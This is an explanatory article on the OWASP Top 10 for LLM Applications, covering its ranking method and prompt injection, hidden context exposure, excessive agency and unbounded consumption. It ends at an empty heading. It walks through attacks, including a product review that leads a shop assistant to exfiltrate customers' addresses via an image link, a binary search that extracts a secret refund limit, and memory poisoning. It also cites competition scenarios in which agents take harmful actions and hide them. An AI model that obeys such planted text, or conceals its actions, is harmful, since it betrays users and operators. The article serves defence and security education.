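# OWASP risk categories for LLM applications: prompt manipulation, plugin exploitation and resource exhaustion

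## How an LLM application works and what a risk category is

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists ten kinds of security risk in software that uses large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a nonprofit foundation in the United States. OWASP started in December 2001 and runs open projects that produce code, documentation and standards for software security. Its best-known list covers ordinary web applications, while its GenAI Security Project produces the LLM list. OWASP (2026) reports that the project has more than 30,000 members, dates the current edition 3 August 2026, and credits hundreds of AI security experts with writing it.

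An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the reply. It includes the data stores, tools and interfaces around the model, and how much harm a bad output can do depends on these components. For example, an online shop might have a customer-support assistant that reads incoming emails, searches the company's documents, queries the order database and can issue refunds.

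### The path of one request

A customer writes that the kettle from order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

1. The application assembles the context window, which is everything the model reads for one reply. It puts in the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, the customer's email and any earlier messages in the thread. It also searches the company's documents for passages about damaged goods and pastes in the best matches, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.
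2. The application sends all of this to the model. Software on the model's side cuts the text into tokens, units that are often parts of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the output is complete.
3. The first output is a structured request to run a tool, meaning a function outside the model. It might look like `{"tool": "look_up_order", "order_id": "48213"}`. The model produces this text in the same way as any other text, and the text does nothing by itself.
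4. The application parses the request and checks its arguments, if the developer wrote a check. It then runs the function, logging in to the order database with the application's own account.
5. The application adds the result (one kettle, €39, delivered on Tuesday) to the context window and calls the model again. This time the output is a request to issue a refund, and the application passes it to the payment system.
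6. On the third call the output is an ordinary message, which the application emails to the customer.
7. The model's provider charges the shop for the tokens that the model read and wrote in all three calls. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the application sends the earlier text again each time. If the first call took in 3,000 tokens and each tool step added 200, the three calls would read 9,600 tokens between them, all for one kettle.

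Nobody programmed the sequence "look up the order, then refund it". The developer wrote the tools and the instructions, and the order of steps came out of the model. An application that calls tools repeatedly and chooses its next step from the results is an agent, and the shop's assistant is a small one. (Documents from 2023 say "plugin" where people now say "tool".)

Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking applications to outside functions. An MCP server publishes the names and descriptions of its tools, and the application copies them into the context window. The shop could use MCP to add a courier's parcel-tracking service without building its own connector. The context window would then contain text written by the courier as well as the shop's refund policy.

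Outsiders can write text at several points on this path. The application uses its authority each time it runs a tool, and the shop pays for each model call. These three facts are the basis for prompt manipulation, tool exploitation and resource exhaustion, respectively.

### Text from outsiders

The customer's email is the obvious place for an outsider to put text that the model will read, but an outsider may also have written an attachment, the delivery note in an order record, a supplier's manual in the document store, or the courier's tracking message. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises treating any outside source that may hold untrusted data as potentially malicious, including sources that reach the model through RAG.

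Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. It is direct if the user supplies it and indirect if it arrives in other content. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes an indirect case. A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the recruiter's LLM, which was supposed to score the CV, follows it and approves the candidate. OWASP (2023) noted that such text need not be visible to people, as long as the software parses it.

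Ordinary software had a similar problem, and programmers found a dependable cure. Databases take commands in a language called SQL. If a program glues a customer's text into the middle of a command, the customer can type something that the database will run as part of the command, which is SQL injection. The cure is a parameterized query:

```
query = "SELECT item, total FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?"
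row = database.execute(query, [order_id])
```

The first line fixes the command's structure and leaves a question mark as a slot for the value, which the second line supplies separately. Because the structure is already fixed, the database can only compare the value with the entries in a column, even if the value is valid SQL. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows the same pattern in Java and adds that some parts of a query cannot take a slot and must be handled differently. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010, after which better defaults and a decade of breaches made it rare on websites.

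A prompt has no such slot. The system prompt, the returns policy and the customer's email reach the model as one stream of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can label the parts with markers that most models' interfaces provide, and model makers train their models to give the developer's part priority. But the labels are themselves tokens in the stream, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey an outsider's text. David C describes these methods as attempts to add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way that parameterized queries mitigate SQL injection. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools, OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection also says that there is no clean equivalent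 to a parameterized query.

MITRE illustrates the weakness with a toy program that explains the difference between two catalogue entries. The user types two entry numbers, the program pastes them into a sentence, and the model answers. An attacker adds a request for pirate verse after the second number, and the model ends its answer with the verse. The program encodes the model's output before showing it on a web page, which protects the reader's browser but doesn't stop attackers from adding instructions to the prompt. MITRE fixes this by rejecting any input except the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits.

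That repair works because a valid entry number has a fixed format. An email complaining about a kettle has no such format, and the shop cannot reject every email that contains an instruction, since "please refund me" is one. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective against this weakness in general, but David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C seems right about free text, since MITRE's own example depended on a format that customers' emails don't have.

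### Authority and money

The shop should still use a parameterized query in its order lookup. But suppose something in the email leads the model to request order 48214, which belongs to a stranger. The number is well formed, the query is safe as SQL, and the database returns the stranger's name and purchases. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes authentication, which verifies who an actor is, from authorization, which determines what that actor may access. The database authenticated the assistant correctly, but nothing checked whether the customer was entitled to that record.

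Security people call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority tricks it into acting for them. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", and that the impact of an injection is therefore the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. In the shop, the worst is a refund of any amount on any order. The potential damage is much smaller if the refund function itself checks who placed the order, what they paid and whether the shop has already refunded them. Those checks are ordinary code, so they work whatever the model outputs. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommended the same approach in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, which is to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and to put enforceable controls around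 what it can reach and do.

Tool exploitation does not always require an attacker to trick the model. OWASP's category LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency, covers applications with more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs, so that a bad output causes real damage. The shop loses the same amount of money whether an attacker caused the bad output or the model misread the returns policy.

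Customers can also run up the shop's bill. Sending an email costs them almost nothing, but the shop pays for every token the model reads. Someone who attaches a 400-page manual to a polite question makes the shop spend money without breaking any instruction in the system prompt. A question that sets off dozens of searches has a similar effect, since each result goes into the context window for the next call. The service may slow down for other users, or it may run normally while the charges mount. OWASP's 2023 edition covered both outcomes under LLM04:2023, Model Denial of Service. The current category is LLM06:2026, Unbounded Consumption, which Respan defines by the gap between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the victim.

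### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, impact, category

People often use "vulnerability" for all of these problems, but a real case helps to separate the terms. In February 2025, a flaw was publicly recorded in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a task entry closed to outsiders. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-3303.

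MITRE defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. The weakness here is CWE-1427, in which a product builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. Thousands of products might share it. The vulnerability is the exploitable flaw that resulted in particular versions of GitLab's Enterprise Edition. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw in one product. The attack is what somebody does to exploit the flaw, in this case injecting a prompt. The impact is the resulting harm, here a loss of confidentiality.

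The same weakness can have a different impact. In October 2026 GitLab disclosed another CWE-1427 flaw, which GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists as CVE-2026-96893. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could have inserted content into an AI agent's instructions and caused commands to run under other users' names. MITRE calls the consequences of this weakness entirely contextual. A model that can only generate text might produce something offensive, while one with a code interpreter might let an attacker run programs on the server.

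OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Application Security Risks* describes a risk as a path that an attacker could take through an application to do harm. The size of the risk depends on how likely an attack along that path is and how much harm it would do. The same software can therefore carry different risks in different organisations. OWASP's example is a content management system that one organisation uses for public information and another uses for health records. A support assistant that drafts replies for an employee to send also carries less risk than one that pays refunds without human review, even if the same email fools both.

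A risk category is a heading that groups related problems. MITRE says a category in its own catalogue "is not a weakness" but a structural aid for finding weaknesses that have something in common. OWASP's ten headings are looser still. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency as the first three. The first is named after an attack, the second is an impact, and the third is a design flaw. The GitLab leak of 2025 fits the first two equally well. A category number on a finding therefore indicates the kind of problem, but not which component has the flaw or how much it matters.

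### An awareness list

OWASP describes its Top 10 for web applications as "primarily an awareness document", and as only the bare minimum for anyone who still wants to use it as a coding or testing standard. It is hard to use as a standard because its entries are risks, and many risks cannot be checked by testing alone. For example, a scanner can detect that a program keeps no logs, but finding out whether anybody acts on the logs takes interviews. OWASP recommends a separate document, the Application Security Verification Standard, for verification, and discourages tool vendors from claiming full coverage of the Top 10 because such claims are untrue. Penetration testers have reached a similar view. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) calls it ill-advised to commission a test "according to the Top 10", since the categories have become broader and less concrete.

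Those remarks concern the web list, but the reasons apply at least as strongly to the LLM list. Whether the shop's assistant has excessive agency depends on how much authority its job requires, which no scanner can determine. The LLM list also sets no pass mark that a company could certify against, although Respan observes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

The list is also deliberately incomplete. Contributors to the 2023 edition described 43 distinct threats and voted until ten remained. OWASP now publishes a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers systems where the model acts through tools and keeps memory between sessions. The support assistant issues refunds on its own, so its developers would need to read both lists.

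## How the OWASP list is made and how it has changed

OWASP's contributors choose and rank the ten categories mainly by voting. For the 2023 edition, they cut 43 proposed threats to ten over several rounds of votes. A sub-team then worked on each entry, including its examples, attack scenarios and prevention advice, and OWASP released the text for public review. The voters had little evidence to guide them. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the project first drew up the list. He says people at the time wrongly expected that enough care would largely prevent prompt injection, as it does SQL injection.

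The 2026 edition is the first to use a record of real incidents in ranking the risks. The vote still counts for about three-quarters of the ranking.

### Three editions

The first edition appeared in August 2023. The cover of the 2025 edition is dated 18 November 2024, so an edition's year is not always its year of publication. The current edition's publication date is slightly uncertain. OWASP's download page lists 3 August 2026, but the cover at first showed 4 August, and by 12 August the document listed the date as still to be determined. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security-testing company's guide, notes that the document grew from 46 pages to 122.

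The table lists the categories in their 2026 order and traces each one through the three editions. The last two rows are 2023 categories that no longer have their own entries.

| Category (earlier names in brackets) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | LLM01:2023 | LLM01:2025 | LLM01:2026 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM06:2023 | LLM02:2025 | LLM02:2026 |
| Excessive Agency | LLM08:2023 | LLM06:2025 | LLM03:2026 |
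| Supply Chain (2023: Supply Chain Vulnerabilities) | LLM05:2023 | LLM03:2025 | LLM04:2026 |
| Data and Model Poisoning (2023: Training Data Poisoning) | LLM03:2023 | LLM04:2025 | LLM05:2026 |
| Unbounded Consumption (2023: Model Denial of Service) | LLM04:2023 | LLM10:2025 | LLM06:2026 |
| Misinformation (2023: Overreliance) | LLM09:2023 | LLM09:2025 | LLM07:2026 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (2025: System Prompt Leakage) | none | LLM07:2025 | LLM08:2026 |
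| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | none | LLM08:2025 | LLM09:2026 |
| Improper Output Handling (2023: Insecure Output Handling) | LLM02:2023 | LLM05:2025 | LLM10:2026 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | LLM07:2023 | mostly within LLM06:2025 | mostly within LLM03:2026 |
| Model Theft | LLM10:2023 | partly within LLM10:2025 | partly within LLM06:2026 |

Most of the restructuring happened between 2023 and 2025. No single category replaced Insecure Plugin Design. Excessive Agency now covers what a tool is allowed to do, while a tool that accepts the model's arguments without checking them fits better under Improper Output Handling. Model Denial of Service became Unbounded Consumption.

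Unbounded Consumption also absorbed the part of Model Theft that covers cloning, in which someone sends a model enough queries to train a copy on its answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists this cloning among the harms in the 2026 entry. Stealing the model's files from a server no longer has a heading. Overreliance, which was about people trusting the model too much, became Misinformation, which focuses more on the wrong answer itself.

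The 2026 edition kept all ten subjects but renumbered eight. Because the numbering changes between editions, a category number is nearly useless without a year. "LLM06" meant Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023 and Excessive Agency in 2025, and now means Unbounded Consumption. Old numbers also remain in use. CrowdStrike's *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications* covers the 2023 categories, and OWASP's own landing page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest more than a week after the new one came out.

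### What moved in 2026

Unbounded Consumption rose four places in the new edition, from tenth to sixth, while Excessive Agency rose three, from sixth to third. Citadelo reports this correctly. Several other accounts lead with the rise of Excessive Agency, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application-security tools, wrongly calls it the biggest on the list.

The two rises also seem to have had different causes. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's commentary, says that both the vote and the incident data supported Excessive Agency's rise, whereas Unbounded Consumption rose because of the vote. If so, incident data contributed little to Unbounded Consumption's rise, which was the largest in the first edition to use such data.

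Improper Output Handling had the largest fall, from fifth to tenth, although OWASP widened its scope. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that "everything above it got more urgent" and that output handling had not become safe. The table supports part of this explanation. Three categories that ranked below output handling in 2025 (Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation) climbed past it, which alone would have moved it to eighth. The other two places were lost to System Prompt Leakage, which has a new name, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, even though each of those fell one place. The fall still doesn't show that output handling is safe, because a ranking doesn't measure absolute risk.

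Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, disputes the higher position of Excessive Agency. He argues that a system can repair itself only if people give it enough agency, and that restricting agents will leave their security gaps open for longer. This is mostly an objection to restricting agents as a remedy. Agents with too much access could still be a common cause of damage even if he is right about how to fix the problem.

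### Votes and incidents

For the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Its members built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. According to Wilson, 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The project then weighted the practitioners' vote at 75% and the incident data at 25%.

According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They thought giving the data a one-quarter weight was enough to shift an entry by a "tier" where perception and evidence are far apart, but not enough to let imperfect data rewrite the list.

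This caution seems reasonable for a first attempt. The project discarded 1,075 records, about 14%, because they had too little detail to classify. If the remaining 6,639 were spread evenly over ten categories, each would hold about 664, fewer than the number discarded. If most of the discarded records concerned one type of attack, that category's place in the incident ranking could be badly wrong.

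The vote has its own weaknesses. Practitioners who have seen prompt injection at the top of every edition may put it first partly for that reason, and many people in the field work for companies that sell defences. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advises reading Wilson's commentary on the list with both of his roles in mind, since Wilson led the edition with Rock Lambros and is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. These weaknesses don't show that the vote is wrong, but they make a check from outside the profession worth having, and a one-quarter weight makes that check fairly weak.

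### Do the weights produce the published order?

The simplest way to combine two rankings is to average the positions:

score = 0.75 × (place in the vote) + 0.25 × (place in the incident data)

The lowest score comes first. Prompt injection was first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Its incident place was therefore eleventh at best, and its best possible score is

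0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive Information Disclosure is the entry where, in Invicti's account, the vote and the data "fully agree". Its final position suggests that it was second on both, although Invicti doesn't give the two places separately. In that case its score is

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0

Sensitive Information Disclosure would then comfortably rank first. Even if both rankings had put it third, it would score 3.0 and still rank above prompt injection. Excessive Agency might also rank above prompt injection. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes Excessive Agency as the risk on which expert opinion and the record match most clearly. If that means third place in both rankings, it would also score 3.0, and prompt injection would drop to third.

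The same formula fits Misinformation fairly well. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. Ninth in the vote and second on incidents would give a score of 7.25, while tenth and first would give 7.75, and OWASP put it seventh. Moving from tenth to first on incidents improves a score by only 2.25, so with a quarter of the weight, incident data can raise a category by only a couple of places.

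OWASP therefore must not have averaged the places. It may have averaged points instead, which preserve the size of a lead. Suppose the top category in the vote and the top category on incidents each get 1 point, and the rest get proportionate fractions. With the vote weighted at 75% and incidents at 25%, prompt injection would total about 0.75 if it had 1 for the vote and perhaps almost 0 for incidents. If Sensitive Information Disclosure had 0.8 on incidents, that would add 0.2 to its total, and prompt injection would stay ahead as long as the other category's vote score was below about 0.73. That would be a big lead in the vote, though not an absurd one for a risk that has headed every edition.

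The project leaders may instead have calculated a ranking and then made an exception. Invicti says prompt injection kept first place mainly because of OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, which sounds like a judgment made after the calculation. But according to the leaders' account in ReversingLabs, the 75-to-25 balance determined every final position, which would rule out an exception. Their remark about tiers doesn't explain much either, because prompt injection had a gap of at least ten places, surely a wide one, and didn't move.

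Invicti and ReversingLabs both quote or paraphrase the 2026 document's description of its method, and both give the weights without a formula. To reproduce the list and check it, an outsider would also need the vote totals, the number of incidents in each category, and the rule for combining them.

### The "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the gap on prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Similarly, a bank with guards and a good vault suffers few robberies, but that is no reason to dismiss the guards.

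The difficulty is that a low count can come about in several ways. The number of incidents in the project's data is roughly a product of four quantities:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone reports × share of reports that the classifier files under prompt injection

The defense effect is a claim about the share of attacks that succeed, and the same number of recorded incidents can result from very different shares. In one invented case, attackers make 10,000 attempts and 1% succeed. Victims report half of the successful attacks and the classifier recognizes every report, which gives 50 recorded incidents. In a second invented case, defenses are weaker, and 20% of only 1,000 attempts succeed. Victims again report half, but the classifier recognizes only half of the reports, which also gives 50 recorded incidents.

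Confirming the defence effect would require measuring attempted and successful attacks separately. Logs from companies that run LLM applications could show many attempts and few successes. A comparison of applications with strong and weak defences that face similar attacks would be better evidence, as would a success rate that fell after a company added protection. The accounts of the 2026 edition contain no such comparison. Citadelo says that exploitation in production is becoming rarer, but a single year's count cannot show a trend.

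There is also reason to doubt that defences are effective enough to push the leading risk out of the top ten. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. Both could be true, because a company can limit what a fooled model does without making the model harder to fool, and an injection that achieved nothing would probably never enter a database. But this explanation depends on developers having adopted such containment, which the 2026 document is still urging them to do.

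Data leaks also fit poorly with the idea that defensive spending hides injection from the incident data. Companies were spending heavily to prevent leaks long before LLMs existed, yet Sensitive Information Disclosure ranked high on incidents. Perhaps leaks are harder to keep quiet, but that would explain the ranking through reporting rather than defence.

Under-reporting is a strong rival explanation. Suppose an email tricks the online shop's assistant into paying a false refund. The shop would probably write off the money as fraud, change the assistant and tell nobody. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will only partly help. Since 11 September 2026, as Constantin reports, it has given manufacturers 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. But the Act governs products, not how a business deploys an agent, so the shop's refund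 would most likely stay out of the statistics.

Vulnerability databases may also be a poor fit because they record flaws in particular products, while many of the applications that prompt injection affects are in-house systems that nobody else can install. Many companies could have the same weakness without it ever appearing in a database. The two GitLab flaws show that prompt injection can appear in these databases, but GitLab is a widely used product with a process for publishing its flaws.

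The classifiers may also undercount prompt injection. Some incidents, like the GitLab leak of 2025, fit two of OWASP's categories. If a classifier assigns only one category to each record, it may put such an incident under Sensitive Information Disclosure, because the report is likely to focus on what leaked, or under Excessive Agency if the result was a harmful action. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives an error rate for the classifiers or mentions whether a record could count under more than one category.

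This last explanation would be easy to test. A few people could read several hundred of the 6,639 records and label each one twice, once for how the trouble started and once for the harm. If the number of injections rose sharply, labelling would explain most of the low count. The labelling explanation seems at least as likely as the defense effect, because injection is often only the first step towards some other harm.

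Most of these explanations support OWASP's decision to keep prompt injection near the top, because they imply that the public count understates the problem. They have different implications for how a company should spend its security budget. Invicti concludes that low counts "mean the defenses are working", but if incidents are going unreported or being labelled as something else, the defences may be failing without anyone noticing.

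### Misinformation

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents. Invicti describes this gap as the widest on the list. OWASP's explanation here is that the voters' views are out of date. Applications now use a model's answers to call tools and write code, so a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action before anyone reads it. Mend.io adds that security people are used to looking for attackers, but a model can be wrong without an attacker being involved.

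Both points are plausible. A security team may well regard a wrong answer as a quality problem for some other department, and vote accordingly.

But the incident data deserves the same suspicion here as for prompt injection. Part of it came from a database of AI harms, which is bound to contain many cases of AI being wrong because people notice those cases and journalists write about them. Someone who receives a false answer can often discover the error and has no reason to hide it, while the operator of a hijacked agent may never discover the attack and has good reason to keep quiet if it does. The two categories could therefore have very different incident counts even if they caused equal harm.

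The classifier could add to the difference by making the misinformation category look larger than it is. OWASP's category covers applications that give credible but wrong output to someone who relies on it. In everyday use, "misinformation" also includes fake videos and political propaganda that people produce on purpose with AI, and a program that sorted records by general subject might put both in the same category.

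A high incident count also does not establish a high cost. Mend.io claims the incident record shows that the most expensive failures involved no attacker. The published accounts of the method describe counting incidents but not weighting them by the money lost, so a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong opening hours could count as much as an agent that deletes a database.

OWASP could help explain the gap between the vote and the incident ranking by publishing the incident ranking separately for each source. If Misinformation ranks near the top in the vulnerability databases as well as in the AI-harm database, the voters have probably underestimated it. If it ranks high only in the AI-harm database, much of the gap may come from the choice of sources, and its two-place rise in 2026 would be harder to justify.

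## Prompt manipulation

Two of OWASP's categories concern the text in the context window. LLM01:2026, Prompt Injection, covers input that changes what the model does. LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure, covers outsiders learning the instructions and other material that the developer put in the context window, which often helps them tailor an injection.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection does not require an attacker. The 2026 definition depends on what the developer intended, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that the input can come from a legitimate user. For example, a customer could accidentally cause a prompt injection by forwarding an old email thread to the online shop, if a line about cancelling a different order leads the assistant to cancel the kettle order.

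Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its safety rules, for example by having it explain how to build a weapon. OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM01*, used the term as another name for direct injection. According to Respan, the 2026 edition treats jailbreaking as only one kind of direct injection. A customer who talks an AI assistant into refunding €500 for a €39 kettle has injected a prompt directly but has not jailbroken the model. Paying a refund is an ordinary action, so a model with excellent safety training may still do it.

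Researchers often distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "jailbreak" for an attack by a user against the model's designer and "prompt injection" for an attack by an outsider against the user. The €500 refund fits neither definition, because the user is working against the shop. Most of the success rates below therefore concern indirect injection and may not apply to a company whose main worry is dishonest customers.

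Whether an injection is direct or indirect also depends on who is using the assistant. A customer's email is direct input if the customer is the user, but indirect input if an employee asks the assistant to summarise the shop's inbox, because the employee did not write the email.

### Routes into the context window

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an indirect injection requires only that the attacker can place content where the agent will look. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between the user and the agent. The table compares the main routes of injection.

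| Route | Who writes the text | When the model reads it | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The user | Immediately | The rest of the conversation |
| Web page or email | Anyone who can publish a page or send a message | When the user or agent opens it | Usually the rest of the task |
| Retrieved document | Anyone who can add to the document store | When a question matches it, perhaps months later | Until someone removes the document |
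| Tool result | The tool's operator, or whoever filled in the record it returns | Right after the tool runs | Usually the rest of the task |
| Image or audio | Whoever made the file | When the application passes the file to the model | As long as the application keeps supplying the file |
| Persistent memory | Often the model itself, after an earlier injection | In later sessions | Until someone deletes the entry |

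An injection lasts only as long as the application keeps sending it to the model. In a conversation, a message from the first turn can still affect the tenth. If the application starts a new context window for each email, an injection in one email has no direct effect on the next.

A malicious retrieved document can do damage for much longer. The attacker has to get it into the store and make it similar enough to a likely question for the search to select it. It can then reach many users. Tool results are easy to overlook as a source of attacks because they come from the company's own systems, even when an outsider wrote part of the record.

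OWASP added cross-modal attacks, which hide instructions in images or sound, to the 2026 entry. A filter that checks only an email's text misses words in an attached photograph, but a model that accepts images can read them. Invicti describes this route as mostly undefended. Plain text can also hide content from a human reviewer. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from the training company HackerDNA, describes Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but still reach the model.

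Persistent memory can make the effects of an injection last. Suppose the shop's assistant keeps notes on customers, and a malicious email leads it to note that one customer's refunds need no checks. Deleting the email doesn't remove the note. Next month the application loads the note as part of the customer's history, where it looks like something the shop established. *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (2025) proposes treating malicious logic in an agent's memory as a separate class of vulnerability, and reports evidence for it from 1,700 test cases on major LLM platforms.

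### An indirect injection in the online shop

Suppose the shop's document search also covers product reviews. An attacker wants customers' home addresses and has no access to the shop's systems.

1. The attacker posts a review of the kettle. It mentions cracks and damaged deliveries, so that the search will find it, and then describes an extra step for handling damage claims.
2. Weeks later, an honest customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The application searches for passages about damaged kettles and pastes the review into the context window beside the real returns policy.
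3. The model requests the customer's order record, as it would for any claim. The application runs the lookup, and the customer's name and address enter the context window.
4. The model follows the extra step from the review. It writes a polite reply and includes an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and has the customer's details at the end.
5. The application emails the reply. If the customer's email program loads the image automatically, it requests that web address, and the attacker's server records the details.

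The customer asked for nothing unusual and received a helpful answer. OWASP described this use of an image link in 2023, and in 2025 researchers disclosed a similar method in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The review also doesn't have to tell the model to ignore the shop's instructions. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers commonly succeed by presenting the malicious task as a step the model must complete before it can finish the user's task. A strong tendency to help the customer may therefore make a model more likely to comply.

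### Hidden Context Exposure

The 2025 edition's category covered leaks of the system prompt. LLM08:2026 extends to anything the application puts into the context window without meaning to show it to users, such as retrieved policy text, case-routing rules, and tool schemas, which list each tool's name and parameters. It covers both word-for-word copies and information that an outsider infers or reconstructs.

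*Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag, gives three cases. In the first, a tool definition contains the key to an outside service, and an attacker who extracts it can use that service directly. In the second, an attacker finds the code for premium customers in a support chatbot's system prompt and impersonates one. In the third, the attacker learns only which tools exist and what parameters they take. This leak contains no password and breaks no rule, but it lets the attacker write an injection for a specific action instead of guessing.

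Hiding this material is difficult because the model has to read it to use it. Even a model that never repeated its instructions would reveal some of them by following them. Suppose the shop's assistant approves refunds up to a secret limit, in whole euros between €1 and €100, and passes larger claims to an employee. A customer could ask whether a €50 item would qualify, then €75 or €25 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, and because 2⁷ is 128, seven questions are enough to find the limit. The customer could then keep every false claim just below it.

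OWASP advises designers to assume that outsiders can discover the hidden context, and Invicti quotes OWASP as saying that nothing in that context "should be considered a secret". The refund limit can stay in the prompt as long as the payment code enforces it and publishing it wouldn't harm the shop, but a database password can't, because someone who has it no longer needs the model to reach the data. SecureFlag likewise says that the wording of a prompt is rarely the real problem, and that a leak is critical mainly when the prompt contains credentials or when the application relies on the prompt's secrecy to control who may do what.

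### How often injections succeed

*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications. The demonstrations showed that the attack was practical but did not measure how often it would work. *A Systematic Survey* reports that two later benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, found success rates above 60% across leading models, and that an evaluation of coding agents, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, found rates of 50% to 80%.

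A large public competition produced much lower figures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operated a computer screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to cause a specific harmful action. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains an injected instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

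An attempt usually counted as a success only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a model judged that the final reply concealed it. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both of these models now have successors.

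The competition's 3.2% success rate is low partly because it counts every attempt, including participants' early experiments. An attack that caused harm but left a clue in the reply usually failed, and no attack could count as a success unless a participant submitted it for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8% of those succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. The gap between 3.2% and 60% therefore doesn't show that injection has nearly gone away.

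Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find that out first, though a leak of hidden context would supply some of it. But "upper bound" seems too strong for an average over 464 people of very different ability. A few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, and an expert working alone would presumably beat the average.

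Successes also kept arriving at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, so persistence pays. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts. At 0.5%, it would take 139 attempts, which is a real obstacle if each one costs money or might raise an alarm, but a small one for someone who can send emails automatically. These numbers only indicate the scale because they assume that attempts are independent, while in practice people learn from failures and some scenarios are harder than others.

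Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which made some of the models, co-wrote the study, and AI companies helped sponsor the contest. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour one. They also turned off extended reasoning for most models, so the ranking may not reflect normal use. Newer benchmarks include *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests injection in long contexts, and *INFUSE* (2026), which tests indirect injection in agentic systems.

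### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

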